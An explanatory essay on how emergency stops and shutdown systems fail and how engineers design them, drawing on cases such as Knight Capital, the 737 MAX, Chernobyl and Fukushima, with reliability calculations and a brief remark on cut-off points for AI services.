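The computer kept running on 26 and 27 October, but it lacked the almost perfect information it needed about every ambulance's location and status, because of radio blackspots, overloaded channels and crews who missed a button or took a different vehicle. It then sent two ambulances to one incident or overlooked a closer ambulance. These mistakes generated warnings faster than staff could clear them, and the growing list slowed the computer. Patients still waiting rang again, which tied up the people answering new calls. At the peak, callers waited an average of about ten minutes for an answer.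 The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* says some ambulances took several hours to arrive.

The service carried fewer patients on each of those days than its daily average for October, although management initially suggested that demand had been unusually high. The failure itself caused many of the extra telephone calls.

Staff cleared the computer's list of warnings to try to speed it up. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry found that this probably increased the number of incidents without an ambulance. On the afternoon of 27 October, more than a day after the switch, the control room went back to printed forms and human allocators. This worked reasonably well, probably in part because staff had been working that way until the day before.

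A second failure followed on 4 November. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in some code that used up a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance was sent out. Shortly after 2 a.m. the memory ran out and the system froze. Restarting the workstations didn't help, and the backup server failed to take over. It was designed for the paperless system, and nobody had tested it with the printers the service had added as a temporary measure. Staff listened to the call recordings to make sure they hadn't missed anyone, then went back fully to paper. Few calls come in at that hour, so the disruption was small.

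It is uncertain whether the October failure killed anyone. *Safety failure*, a case study of medical computing, repeats a belief that about 20 people died. The inquiry team said that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death, and asked news organisations to make this clear. That undermines the figure of 20, but it doesn't show that the delays were harmless, since a coroner may be unable to tell whether an earlier ambulance would have saved a patient.

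The inquiry team and the staff it interviewed still wanted the service to automate its dispatching. The team recommended introducing the system in steps, proving each one before starting the next, and expected the work to take up to four years.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error lasting about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

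Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' large orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Its servers still held code called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

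On 27 July 2012 Knight began installing new code, a few servers at a time, so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code used the same internal flag that had once activated Power Peg. Installing it in stages was a sensible precaution, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require anyone to check his work.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more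 than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't have.

Senior staff at Knight could see a huge position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight's monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened, didn't display the limits, gave no automatic warning and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which program was responsible.

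Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians tried to diagnose the problem while the orders continued. They also tried a normally sensible repair, returning the seven servers that were working properly to the previous version of the code. That version still contained Power Peg, so the change activated the same fault on those servers as well.

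Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped new orders but left Knight with the position it had already built up. Every minute the firm spent looking for the fault added to that position, which it would have to unwind at a loss even if the search succeeded.

The SEC found that Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the agency had adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. Brokers must keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

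Under this rule, a limit has to stop an order before it reaches the market, so having someone watch a screen is not enough. Knight had checks at earlier stages but no adequate check on what SMARS sent out, such as a comparison between the orders entering the program and those leaving it. Its staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that the controls complied, but they hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight's chief executive had certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this wording was an unintentional error.

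Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. Its trading loss was about 38 times as large, so avoiding such a loss was already a much stronger financial reason than the penalty to install an automatic limit. The firm also knew how to build such a limit, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when losses passed a set level. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. According to the SEC, it fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

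### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

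MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down, pause after the pilot corrected it, and then push it down again. Boeing left MCAS out of its pilot manuals. It assumed pilots would treat any unwanted movement as a familiar fault called runaway trim and respond within about four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

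Pilots could stop MCAS with a pair of cutout switches between their seats, which disconnected the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. They could then adjust the stabiliser by turning a large wheel by hand. On the previous generation of 737, one switch cut off automatic adjustments but left the electric buttons on the pilots' control columns working. On the MAX, either switch also disabled the buttons, so pilots who stopped MCAS this way lost the easiest way to reverse its adjustments.

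The switches worked on 28 October 2018, when a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. The crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, eventually used them and landed safely. But they didn't fully report what had happened, and the airline kept the aircraft in service. The next morning another crew flew it as Lion Air flight 610. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times before handing control to the first officer, who corrected it less effectively. Neither used the switches. They faced several misleading warnings at once, and the stabilizer moved intermittently, whereas in a typical runaway it moves continuously. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts.

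Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then reminded pilots how to deal with runaway trim, and Boeing began preparing a software fix. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying, relying on pilots to use a stop within seconds even though a crew had just failed to use it over several minutes.

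The second crash raised more serious doubts about the switches, because this time the pilots used them. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off. Ethiopia's accident investigators found that the crew moved the switches to cutout about 35 seconds after MCAS first pushed the nose down. The motor stopped, but the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it. With the engines still at take-off power, the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn by hand. More than two minutes later, someone evidently reconnected the motor, since the flight recorder shows two brief electric adjustments. MCAS pushed the nose down again and the crew couldn't recover. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

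Investigators disagree about how much responsibility the Ethiopian crew bore. American and French investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to how the pilots flew the plane, including their failure to reduce engine power. The manual trim wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed. But an off switch that works only if the crew also manages the plane's speed well, while several warnings are going off at once, is less dependable than Boeing had assumed.

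*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed the plane's accidents on faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and weak oversight by the FAA. It also found that Boeing had been under pressure to keep to its schedule. The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That criticism doesn't change the main technical facts, because the MCAS flight-control software did depend on one sensor and was left out of the manuals.

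The FAA grounded the 737 MAX 8 and 9 on 13 March, citing satellite data and wreckage evidence that suggested the two crashes were similar. The order barred American airlines from flying the planes and barred anyone else from flying them in US territory.

The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, about 20 months later, but each aircraft had to meet certain conditions before it could carry passengers again. Airlines had to install software that compared the readings from both sensors and disabled MCAS if they didn't match. The new MCAS could act only once each time the sensors detected a high nose, and a pilot could always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Airlines also had to separate some of the wiring to the stabiliser, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. Europe cleared the aircraft in January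 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

### Where the time went

The four cases failed the timing condition at three different stages: detecting the fault, deciding how to respond, and getting the danger to subside after the stop.

| Case | Time available | Time taken to stop | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler | A fraction of a second | 0.3 seconds for the automatic shutoff | Detection: the shutoff waited for three high readings |
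| London Ambulance Service | Minutes for a critically ill patient | More than a day | Decision: service got worse without a crash, and the paper backup was gone |
| Knight Capital | Perhaps a second before the account passed its limit | About 45 minutes | Decision: staff looked for the fault while still connected to the market |
| 737 MAX, Ethiopian flight 302 | Less than four minutes | About 35 seconds to use the switches | Settling: the nose-down setting remained and the wheel was too hard to turn |

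The four cases called for different safeguards, and a faster manual shutoff would have done little in any of them. The Therac-25 needed a shutoff that reacted to the first high reading, which AECL later added. Knight needed an automatic limit on trading, and the Ethiopian crew needed a way to stop MCAS without losing electric trim. London's managers mainly needed to keep the paper system running and decide in advance when to return to it.

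These four cases can't show how often early deployment goes badly, because investigators studied them only after they had failed. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to list launches before knowing how they turned out, then count the failures. The warning signs are hard to judge for the same reason. London's dispatch system went live with 81 open faults, but the inquiry team didn't say how many remain open when a successful dispatch system goes live. Even the Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident.

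Comparing systems that had the same fault gives better grounds for believing that a particular protection mattered than listing disasters does. The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, but it blew fuses instead of injuring patients. The Lion Air aircraft had the same faulty sensor on two consecutive flights, and only the crew that used the cutout switches landed. Neither comparison is a controlled experiment, and the crew that landed also had an extra pilot to help them.

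## How do engineers build a stop that works?

The Therac-20's protective circuits prevented overdoses because they did not rely on the software that contained the error. The most important rule in designing a stop is independence, because a stop that shares a program, network or power supply with the machine may fail when the machine does. Engineers also keep the stop simple, make the machine stop if the signal disappears, give the stop priority over all other commands, require a deliberate restart and test everything regularly.

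Engineers can test a stop completely if it is simple enough. Five on-off switches have only 32 combinations of settings, so a technician can try them all in an afternoon, but a large program has too many possible inputs for anyone to try.

The rule about lost signals deals with faults that nobody has noticed. Current flows through a typical emergency stop button while the machine runs, and pressing the button interrupts it. A cut wire or loose terminal also interrupts the current, so the machine stops and somebody looks for the fault. If pressing the button completed a circuit instead, a broken wire could go unnoticed until an emergency, when the button would do nothing.

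### The emergency stop button

The international standard for emergency stops on machines is ISO 13850. ISO (2006) defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers, so a worker shouldn't have to confirm a choice on a screen or enter a password. The first edition, ISO (1996), requires the emergency stop to override all other functions in every operating mode, except for equipment that releases trapped people. For example, rollers that have caught someone's hand may need power to open again.

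After an emergency stop, someone has to reset the button and then give a separate command to start the machine. If a worker has climbed inside to clear a jam and a colleague resets the button, the machine stays stopped. After a treatment pause on the Therac-25, by contrast, one key both dismissed the fault and turned the beam back on.

iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the standard's 2006 edition, lists a red button on a yellow background, parts that tolerate dust and vibration, and measures for testing the stop and preventing accidental use. Where workers stop a machine by pulling a rope, someone must inspect the rope before resetting the stop.

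Designers also have to decide what happens to the power during a stop. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, and the American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes them.

| Category | What happens to the power | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stop cuts it immediately | The machine may coast for a long time |
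| 1 | It stays on while the machine brakes under control, then goes off | Braking depends on the motor and its controls still working |
| 2 | It stays on after the machine has stopped | A control fault could set the machine moving again |

A machine sometimes stops faster if its motor brakes it before the power is cut. A heavy spindle, for example, might take 40 seconds to coast to rest but only 3 seconds with braking. A category 1 stop is then much safer, provided that a separate timer cuts the power if the braking fails. Control Design recommends category 1 for emergencies, but ISO 13850 allows either 0 or 1. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, leaves the choice to a risk assessment of each machine.

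The current edition of ISO 13850, as listed by the American standards institute ANSI, excludes hand-held machines and any machine where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Some machines are more dangerous stopped than running. Even where a button is compulsory, Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a "complementary protective measure", meaning a backup, so a designer can't use it to replace a guard.

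### Automatic shutdown in a process plant

A chemical plant can become dangerous without anyone nearby noticing, so it needs an automatic stop, which engineers call a safety instrumented system. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* describes it as hardware and software that don't take part in daily operation but are always ready to return the plant to safe levels or shut it down.

A stop can protect a vessel that would burst if its pressure rose too far. When a sensor shows the pressure above a set limit, a logic unit closes a valve in the feed pipe. Compressed air holds the valve open against a spring, so the valve also closes if the air supply or the electrical signal fails.

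The shutdown system needs its own sensor. If it shared one with the plant's ordinary controls and that sensor stuck at a low reading, the controls would keep feeding the vessel and the shutdown system wouldn't detect the problem. It also needs its own valve, because a feed valve that has jammed open can't shut off the feed.

The standard IEC 61508, used mainly by equipment makers, covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. If a plant needs a safety system no more than about once a year, the system's average chance of failing when needed must be below 10% for safety integrity level 1, 1% for level 2, 0.1% for level 3 and 0.01% for level 4.

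These limits apply to the complete chain of sensor, logic unit and valve. Suppose that in every million hours the sensor has 0.4 undetected dangerous failures, the logic unit 0.1 and the valve 1.5, for a total of 2. Replacing the logic unit with a perfect computer would remove only a twentieth of these failures, because most of them occur in the valve.

### How likely is the stop to fail?

A safety valve may not move for months. If it jams during that time, the plant keeps running normally and the fault stays hidden until a test or an emergency. Aviation regulators call this a latent failure.

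Let λ be the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T the time between tests. Just after a test, the chance that the system is broken is close to zero. It rises almost in a straight line to about λT just before the next test, so the average is half that:

**average probability of failing when needed ≈ λT / 2**

If a shutdown system fails at a rate of 2 per million hours and is tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours, the average probability that it won't work when needed is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088, or about 0.9%. That meets level 2. If the plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year, the system will fail to provide it about once in 114 years. Testing twice a year would halve the average probability of failure, and leaving the system untested for ten years would raise it to about 8%.

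The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that repairs take no time. Real tests often miss faults, for instance when a technician checks the electronics but doesn't close the valve fully because that would halt production. If the yearly test misses one fault in ten, and those faults remain until an overhaul after ten years, the average rises from 0.9% to about 1.7%.

Adding a second complete channel, so that either can stop the plant, would make a failed stop much less likely if the two channels failed independently. The chance that both are broken at time t after a test would then be (λt)², which averages (λT)² / 3 over the test interval T, or about 0.01%. This is slightly higher than the square of 0.9%, because both channels' chances of being broken peak together, just before the next test.

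But some failures affect both channels. The same dirt may block two valves, or a technician may make the same mistake when setting two sensors. Engineers usually estimate the proportion of such failures from a checklist, since joint failures are too rare for most plants to measure. If the proportion is 5%, shared failures contribute 5% of 0.88%, or 0.044%. Independent failures add about 0.009%, for a total of about 0.05%, five times the figure for fully independent channels.

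| Arrangement | Average probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| One channel, tested yearly | 0.88% |
| Two channels, no shared failures | 0.010% |
| Two channels, 5% shared | 0.053% |
| Three channels, 5% shared | 0.044% |
| Two channels, 2.5% shared | 0.032% |
| Two channels, 5% shared, tested every six months | 0.024% |

A third channel helps much less than halving the shared failures or testing twice as often. As long as 5% of failures affect every channel, the probability stays at about 0.044% or above, however many channels the plant adds. Engineers can reduce shared failures by using different types of sensors, running cables along different routes and having different people calibrate each channel. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a proposal for airliner rules, likewise treats failures with a common cause as a single failure.

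### How independence disappears

On 4 October 2021, Facebook lost the network connecting its data centres. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that someone doing routine maintenance had issued a command to check the network's capacity, which instead disconnected every data centre. An audit tool was supposed to block such mistakes but failed because of a bug. A company spokesman declined to tell Communications of the ACM anything more about the tool.

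A protective feature then made the failure worse. Facebook's smaller facilities answer requests to the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. If a facility can't reach the data centres, it stops advertising its location to the rest of the internet. This makes sense when one facility has a bad connection, because traffic can go to another. But every facility had lost its connection, so they all stopped advertising their locations at once, and nobody could find Facebook's servers even though the DNS servers still worked.

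During Facebook's October 2021 outage, engineers couldn't reach the equipment through the normal network or through out-of-band access, a separate route meant for such emergencies. Many of their diagnostic tools also needed the address system that had just disappeared. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict security slowed their entry and made the equipment hard to change. According to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021), employees had also lost their email, and their digital badges no longer opened office doors. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, measured an outage of more than seven hours in its *Facebook outage analysis*.

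Facebook needed to restart its services rather than stop them, but a remote stop command would have met the same obstacles. Any operator who controls a system only through the network it runs on could lose the ability to stop it, which matters when choosing cut-off points for AI services. Engineers can check for this problem by listing everything the stop needs, including the login page, the staff directory and the door locks, and asking which would still work if the main system failed.

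Regular drills helped Facebook recover from the outage. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have overloaded electrical equipment or caused more crashes. Engineers knew how to bring the load back gradually because they had practised taking whole regions offline, though they had never practised losing the entire network. The company still thought that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That is reasonable for a social network, but would be much harder to defend for a system that could injure people during a seven-hour outage.

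In 2017, attackers targeted a plant's safety system. A US indictment from June 2021 accuses Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute, and others of hacking a foreign refinery and installing malware called Triton on its safety system. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, they designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. The case has not gone to trial. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* calls Triton the first attack aimed directly at a safety instrumented system.

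The software instead caused a fault, and the safety system automatically shut the refinery down twice. The fail-safe design worked, but partly because the attackers had made a mistake. If Triton had worked as intended, the refinery would have kept running without protection, and its operators might not have found out until an emergency. The indictment also alleges that in 2018 the group tried and failed to break into the computers of a company that owned similar refineries in the United States.

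The calculation for two channels assumes that failures are random, so it offers little reassurance against an attack like this. An attacker looks for a weakness that both channels share. If the channels run the same software and the attacker can reach both, the proportion of failures they share is closer to 100% than to 5%. A spring-loaded relief valve helps because it has no software to alter.

### A stop built in from the start

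Rocket engineers build the stop before launch. Ground Based Space Matters' *The FAA Requires both Positive Safety Controls and Risk Caps* (2017) describes how safety staff destroy an off-course rocket by sending a radio signal to a system on board. American rockets generally take off from the coast, so the debris falls into the sea. Planners have in effect prepared a safe place for the rocket to fail. Nuclear missiles on operational duty do not carry a destruct system of this kind.

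For years, *Appendix D to Part 417* (2008) of the Code of Federal Regulations set the detailed American requirements for a rocket's destruct system. The system had to work independently of every other system on the rocket, apart from a few connections that the operator could justify. It needed duplicate components that were structurally, electrically and mechanically separate, and positioned and oriented so that whatever damaged one would not damage the other. It also had to be designed so that no single fault could block it or trigger it in a way that endangered the public.

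The destruct system also had to work on about a sixteenth of the normal radio signal power and remain usable while the rocket broke up. Any stage that could reach a populated area needed either its own complete radio-controlled system or an automatic device to destroy it if it came loose. If that device was electrically triggered, it had to draw its power from the same stage. The system had to end the thrust and disperse liquid fuel without detonating it.

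Some rockets ignited their engines after they had begun moving, for example after an aircraft dropped them. On these rockets, an interlock prevented anyone from arming the ignition until the destruct system was on and armed. On other rockets, operators had to complete the same steps in the same order. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also required a separate tracking source to confirm data from a rocket's own guidance system before safety staff could use that data to decide whether to destroy the rocket.

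The 2008 rules required a predicted reliability of 99.9% with 95% confidence. Showing this through tests alone would take about 3,000 consecutive successes, by the rule of three. Launch companies instead had to combine a reliability analysis with tests of the components, so the predicted reliability depends heavily on the quality of the analysis.

The FAA removed its older rules on 10 March 2026, according to its *Legacy Regulations* page, and all launches now come under a single rule called Part 450. The new rule requires a more reliable stop when a failure could do more harm, measured by the average number of casualties a foreseeable failure would cause if it happened. The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft guide, gives the thresholds for operators that rely on aborting a flight to protect the public. Above 0.01 casualties, the rocket needs a highly reliable abort system.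 Between 0.001 and 0.01, a system with 90% reliability may be enough. Below 0.001, the rule doesn't require one.

Even the weaker requirement, 90% reliability with 95% confidence, would take about 30 successes in a row to demonstrate statistically. The draft says it is typically enough to test one to three sample units of a component in conditions somewhat harsher than those predicted for flight. The FAA would accept the reliability figure as met if the company followed all the design and testing requirements. This may be good engineering, but it makes the figure more a judgement about the process than a measured success rate.

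The draft requires the company to test the finished system from end to end within the 14 days before the planned launch, and again if someone disconnects a cable, lightning strikes or anything else casts doubt on it. The time between sending the command and ending the flight must also be known and repeatable. Suppose a rocket travels 2 kilometres per second and the system takes 1.5 seconds to act. The rocket will cover another 3 kilometres under power, so safety staff need to send the command at least that far before the point where it could endanger a protected area.

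Building a reliable stop costs money. When the FAA relaxed its requirements for some launches, it estimated that changes to flight safety systems would save the industry a total of $52.6 million to $66.6 million over ten years, or about $5 million to $7 million a year, according to FreightWaves' *FAA eases regulations for commercial space transport*.

### Does the stop create a new danger?

Adding a stop also adds a way for the system to fail or for someone to attack it. An explosive charge on a rocket can destroy it when nothing is wrong, and a stranger who presses an escalator's stop button for no reason can injure the riders, as Perez points out. The FAA counts the destruction of a normally functioning rocket as a failure of the safety system. Its draft also requires companies that use fail-safe parts to analyse what happens if those parts end a flight by mistake.

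Designers must balance missed shutdowns against false ones. Suppose each of the two channels in the plant example also causes a false shutdown once in ten years. If either channel can stop the plant, false shutdowns happen about every five years. Requiring both channels to agree makes false shutdowns rare, but raises the chance of a missed shutdown to about 1.7%, nearly twice that of a single channel. Many plants therefore install three channels and stop when any two agree. If 5% of failures are shared between channels, the chance of a missed shutdown is about 0.07%, and most false shutdowns come from faults that affect several channels together.

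Voting doesn't prevent someone from sending a false command, so a remote stop also needs authentication, which checks that the command came from an authorised person. A computer can check a coded radio signal in a fraction of a second, but a person may take much longer to find a password. Knight Capital's faulty program made about 1,500 trades a second, so a 30-second login would have allowed about 45,000 more trades and, at the firm's average rate of loss, cost about $5 million. A brokerage might accept that loss to keep outsiders from halting its trading, but a worker caught in a conveyor can't wait 30 seconds. A button beside the conveyor doesn't need a password because only people in the room can press it.

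Requiring two people to activate the stop protects against one person's mistake or malice, but it makes the stop as slow as the slower of the two. If each person is available 95% of the time, independently of the other, both are available about 90% of the time, and at least one is available 99.75% of the time. The delay is easier to justify when a stop destroys something or is hard to reverse.

Splitting one command into two steps can give some of the same protection with less downside. A rocket's destruct system had to receive a valid "arm" command before it would accept a "destruct" command. Safety staff can send "arm" when they begin to suspect trouble, and then need to send only "destruct" when they are sure.

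Fail-safe defaults prevent attackers from keeping a machine running by blocking the stop command. Suppose a machine needs a "continue" signal every second and stops after missing three in a row. Anyone who cuts the connection will stop the machine within about three seconds. But this also gives saboteurs an easy way to halt it. Stopping after one missed signal would be two seconds faster, but every brief radio fault would then interrupt the work.

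If a machine is safe once it has stopped, designers can put most of the checks on restarting it. They can let one person stop it immediately but require two people with passwords to agree before it restarts, since a delay of several minutes at that point only reduces production.

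## What if stopping the system is itself dangerous?

Some machines are dangerous once they have stopped, so an off switch is safe only if it leaves the machine in a safe state. On the night of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The driver had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes that needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. Unlike fail-safe brakes, which come on when pressure falls, these released. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down as the railway's instructions directed. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people, as Perez recounts.

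### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 the crew of reactor 4 at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine that had lost its steam would spin long enough to power the cooling pumps until backup generators took over. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed AZ-5, the button that drives the control rods into the reactor to shut it down. Nine seconds later, instruments signalled that a fuel channel had burst.

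The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the design of the rods in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report also known as INSAG-7. A reactor runs because neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The upper part of each rod absorbed neutrons and so slowed the reaction. A length of graphite hung below it, to keep water out of the channel when operators raised the rod. Water absorbs some neutrons, but graphite absorbs fewer. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. Pressing the button then had these effects:

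1. The absorbing part began to enter the top of the core, and the reaction there slowed.
2. The graphite moved down and pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel, so the reaction there sped up. At 0.4 metres per second, this took about three seconds.
3. The extra heat boiled more of the cooling water. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction sped up further.
4. Fuel channels burst and the rods jammed about halfway down. They would have needed 18 seconds to go in fully.

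The button was usually safe because some rods were already partly in the core, where their absorbing sections could take effect immediately. The operating rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA published with its own, cited research done after the accident on how this number changed the button's effect. With about 30 rods, the button slowed the reaction strongly. With 15, it had only a weak effect in the first six seconds, and with 7, it sped the reaction up for the first eight. Later calculations put the number before the test at 8. The reactor's power had earlier fallen almost to zero, which let xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, build up, and the crew had pulled out more rods to compensate.

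Engineers had discovered the effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and reactor 4 at Chernobyl. The chief designer told other plants about it and proposed a limit on how many rods operators could fully raise. Nobody put the limit into the operating rules, apparently because most people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The operators knew about the 15-rod minimum but thought its purpose was to keep the power even across the core. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from their desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. No alarm sounded when the figure fell too low.

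Investigators disagree about whether the button started the accident. Nuclear Engineering International describes the view that the slowing pumps let the water boil first and the rods then made things worse. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, replied in the same magazine that the automatic controls had coped and power had not risen. He had an interest in defending his crew, but the Soviet commission also found nothing that required anyone to intervene before the operator pressed the button, and it could not establish why the operator did so.

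The calculations can't settle the question, because changing the assumed starting power by 20% roughly doubles the estimated surge. The IAEA called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and thought the existence of such a flaw was serious enough in itself. It also withdrew much of the blame it had placed on the operators in 1986, though it still criticised them for changing the test on the spot.

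The commission suspected that from about 00:30, using the emergency shutdown would have damaged the reactor. If so, the shutdown was itself a hazard for nearly an hour, and the crew had no way of knowing. Engineers later developed a shutdown system that inserted its rods in 2.5 seconds, and other reactors of this type got a control-room display of the rod margin.

### Fukushima and the heat that remains

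The Chernobyl test concerned a real problem, since a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down. Fission stops within seconds, but the radioactive products of earlier fission keep releasing heat, at first about 6 to 7 per cent of full power. No switch can turn this decay heat off. A common approximation for a reactor that has run for T seconds and been off for t seconds is:

**share of full power ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]**

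The table applies it to a reactor with the heat output of Fukushima Daiichi's units 2 and 3, after a year of running.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Cold water needed per hour if it all boils away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 152 MW | 210 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 26 MW | 35 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 11 MW | 15 tonnes |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 3 MW | 5 tonnes |

When an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake cut the outside power supply, so diesel generators powered the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. All three reactors eventually melted down, even though they had shut down correctly.

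A fail-safe device probably made matters worse at unit 1, which had a cooling system that could run without pumps. The system's valves were designed to close automatically if their control circuits lost power, to contain a possible leak from the pipes. Japan's government investigation committee concluded that the flood triggered this response and cut off the cooling. Closing the valves is harmless when a pipe has burst, but not when the reactor has no other cooling.

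Units 5 and 6 avoided meltdown because one air-cooled generator survived and could power both. They had already been off for inspection and were producing much less heat, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the most important factor after the shutdown was whether the cooling had power.

### A stop that spreads

In a network, stopping one part can put people elsewhere in difficulty. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), examines a 2013 incident. If a passenger pulled the alarm while any part of the train was at a platform, the train braked. Otherwise it continued to the next station, where staff could help. At Holland Park, the first alarm came just after departure and stopped the train within about five metres, with part of the front carriage in the tunnel.

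The driver could not safely open the doors, because passengers in the front carriage might have stepped out beside a live rail. The rules required him to find out what was wrong first. Over the intercom, passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they said "fight". Control had received a report of a burning smell at the previous station, but nobody told him. He left his cab to investigate and made no announcement to the whole train, while passengers set off more alarms. About 100 seconds after the train stopped, the first passengers climbed out between the carriages. They reached the platform, although Perez writes that they reached the track.

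The driver opened the platform doors just under four minutes after the stop. By then the stop had trapped another train in the tunnel behind, and about 800 people had to leave the station, many by a long spiral staircase. There was no fire and nobody reported an injury, but four minutes behind locked doors could have been fatal in an actual fire.

### Weighing false alarms against missed ones

Operators sometimes make a stop harder to use because they fear false alarms. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority at first chose not to publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it worried that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled him. Such misuse does happen. One English train company counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or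 about 19 minutes each.

A simple rule compares the two risks. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that stopping would avoid if it is real, and C the harm that stopping would cause if it is a false alarm:

**stop if p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently if p > C / (C + H)**

Suppose a gas alarm sounds at a chemical plant. A prompt shutdown would avoid £50 million of harm from a real leak, and a needless one would cost £500,000. The operator should shut the plant down if the chance of a leak is above 0.5 / 50.5, or about 1%.

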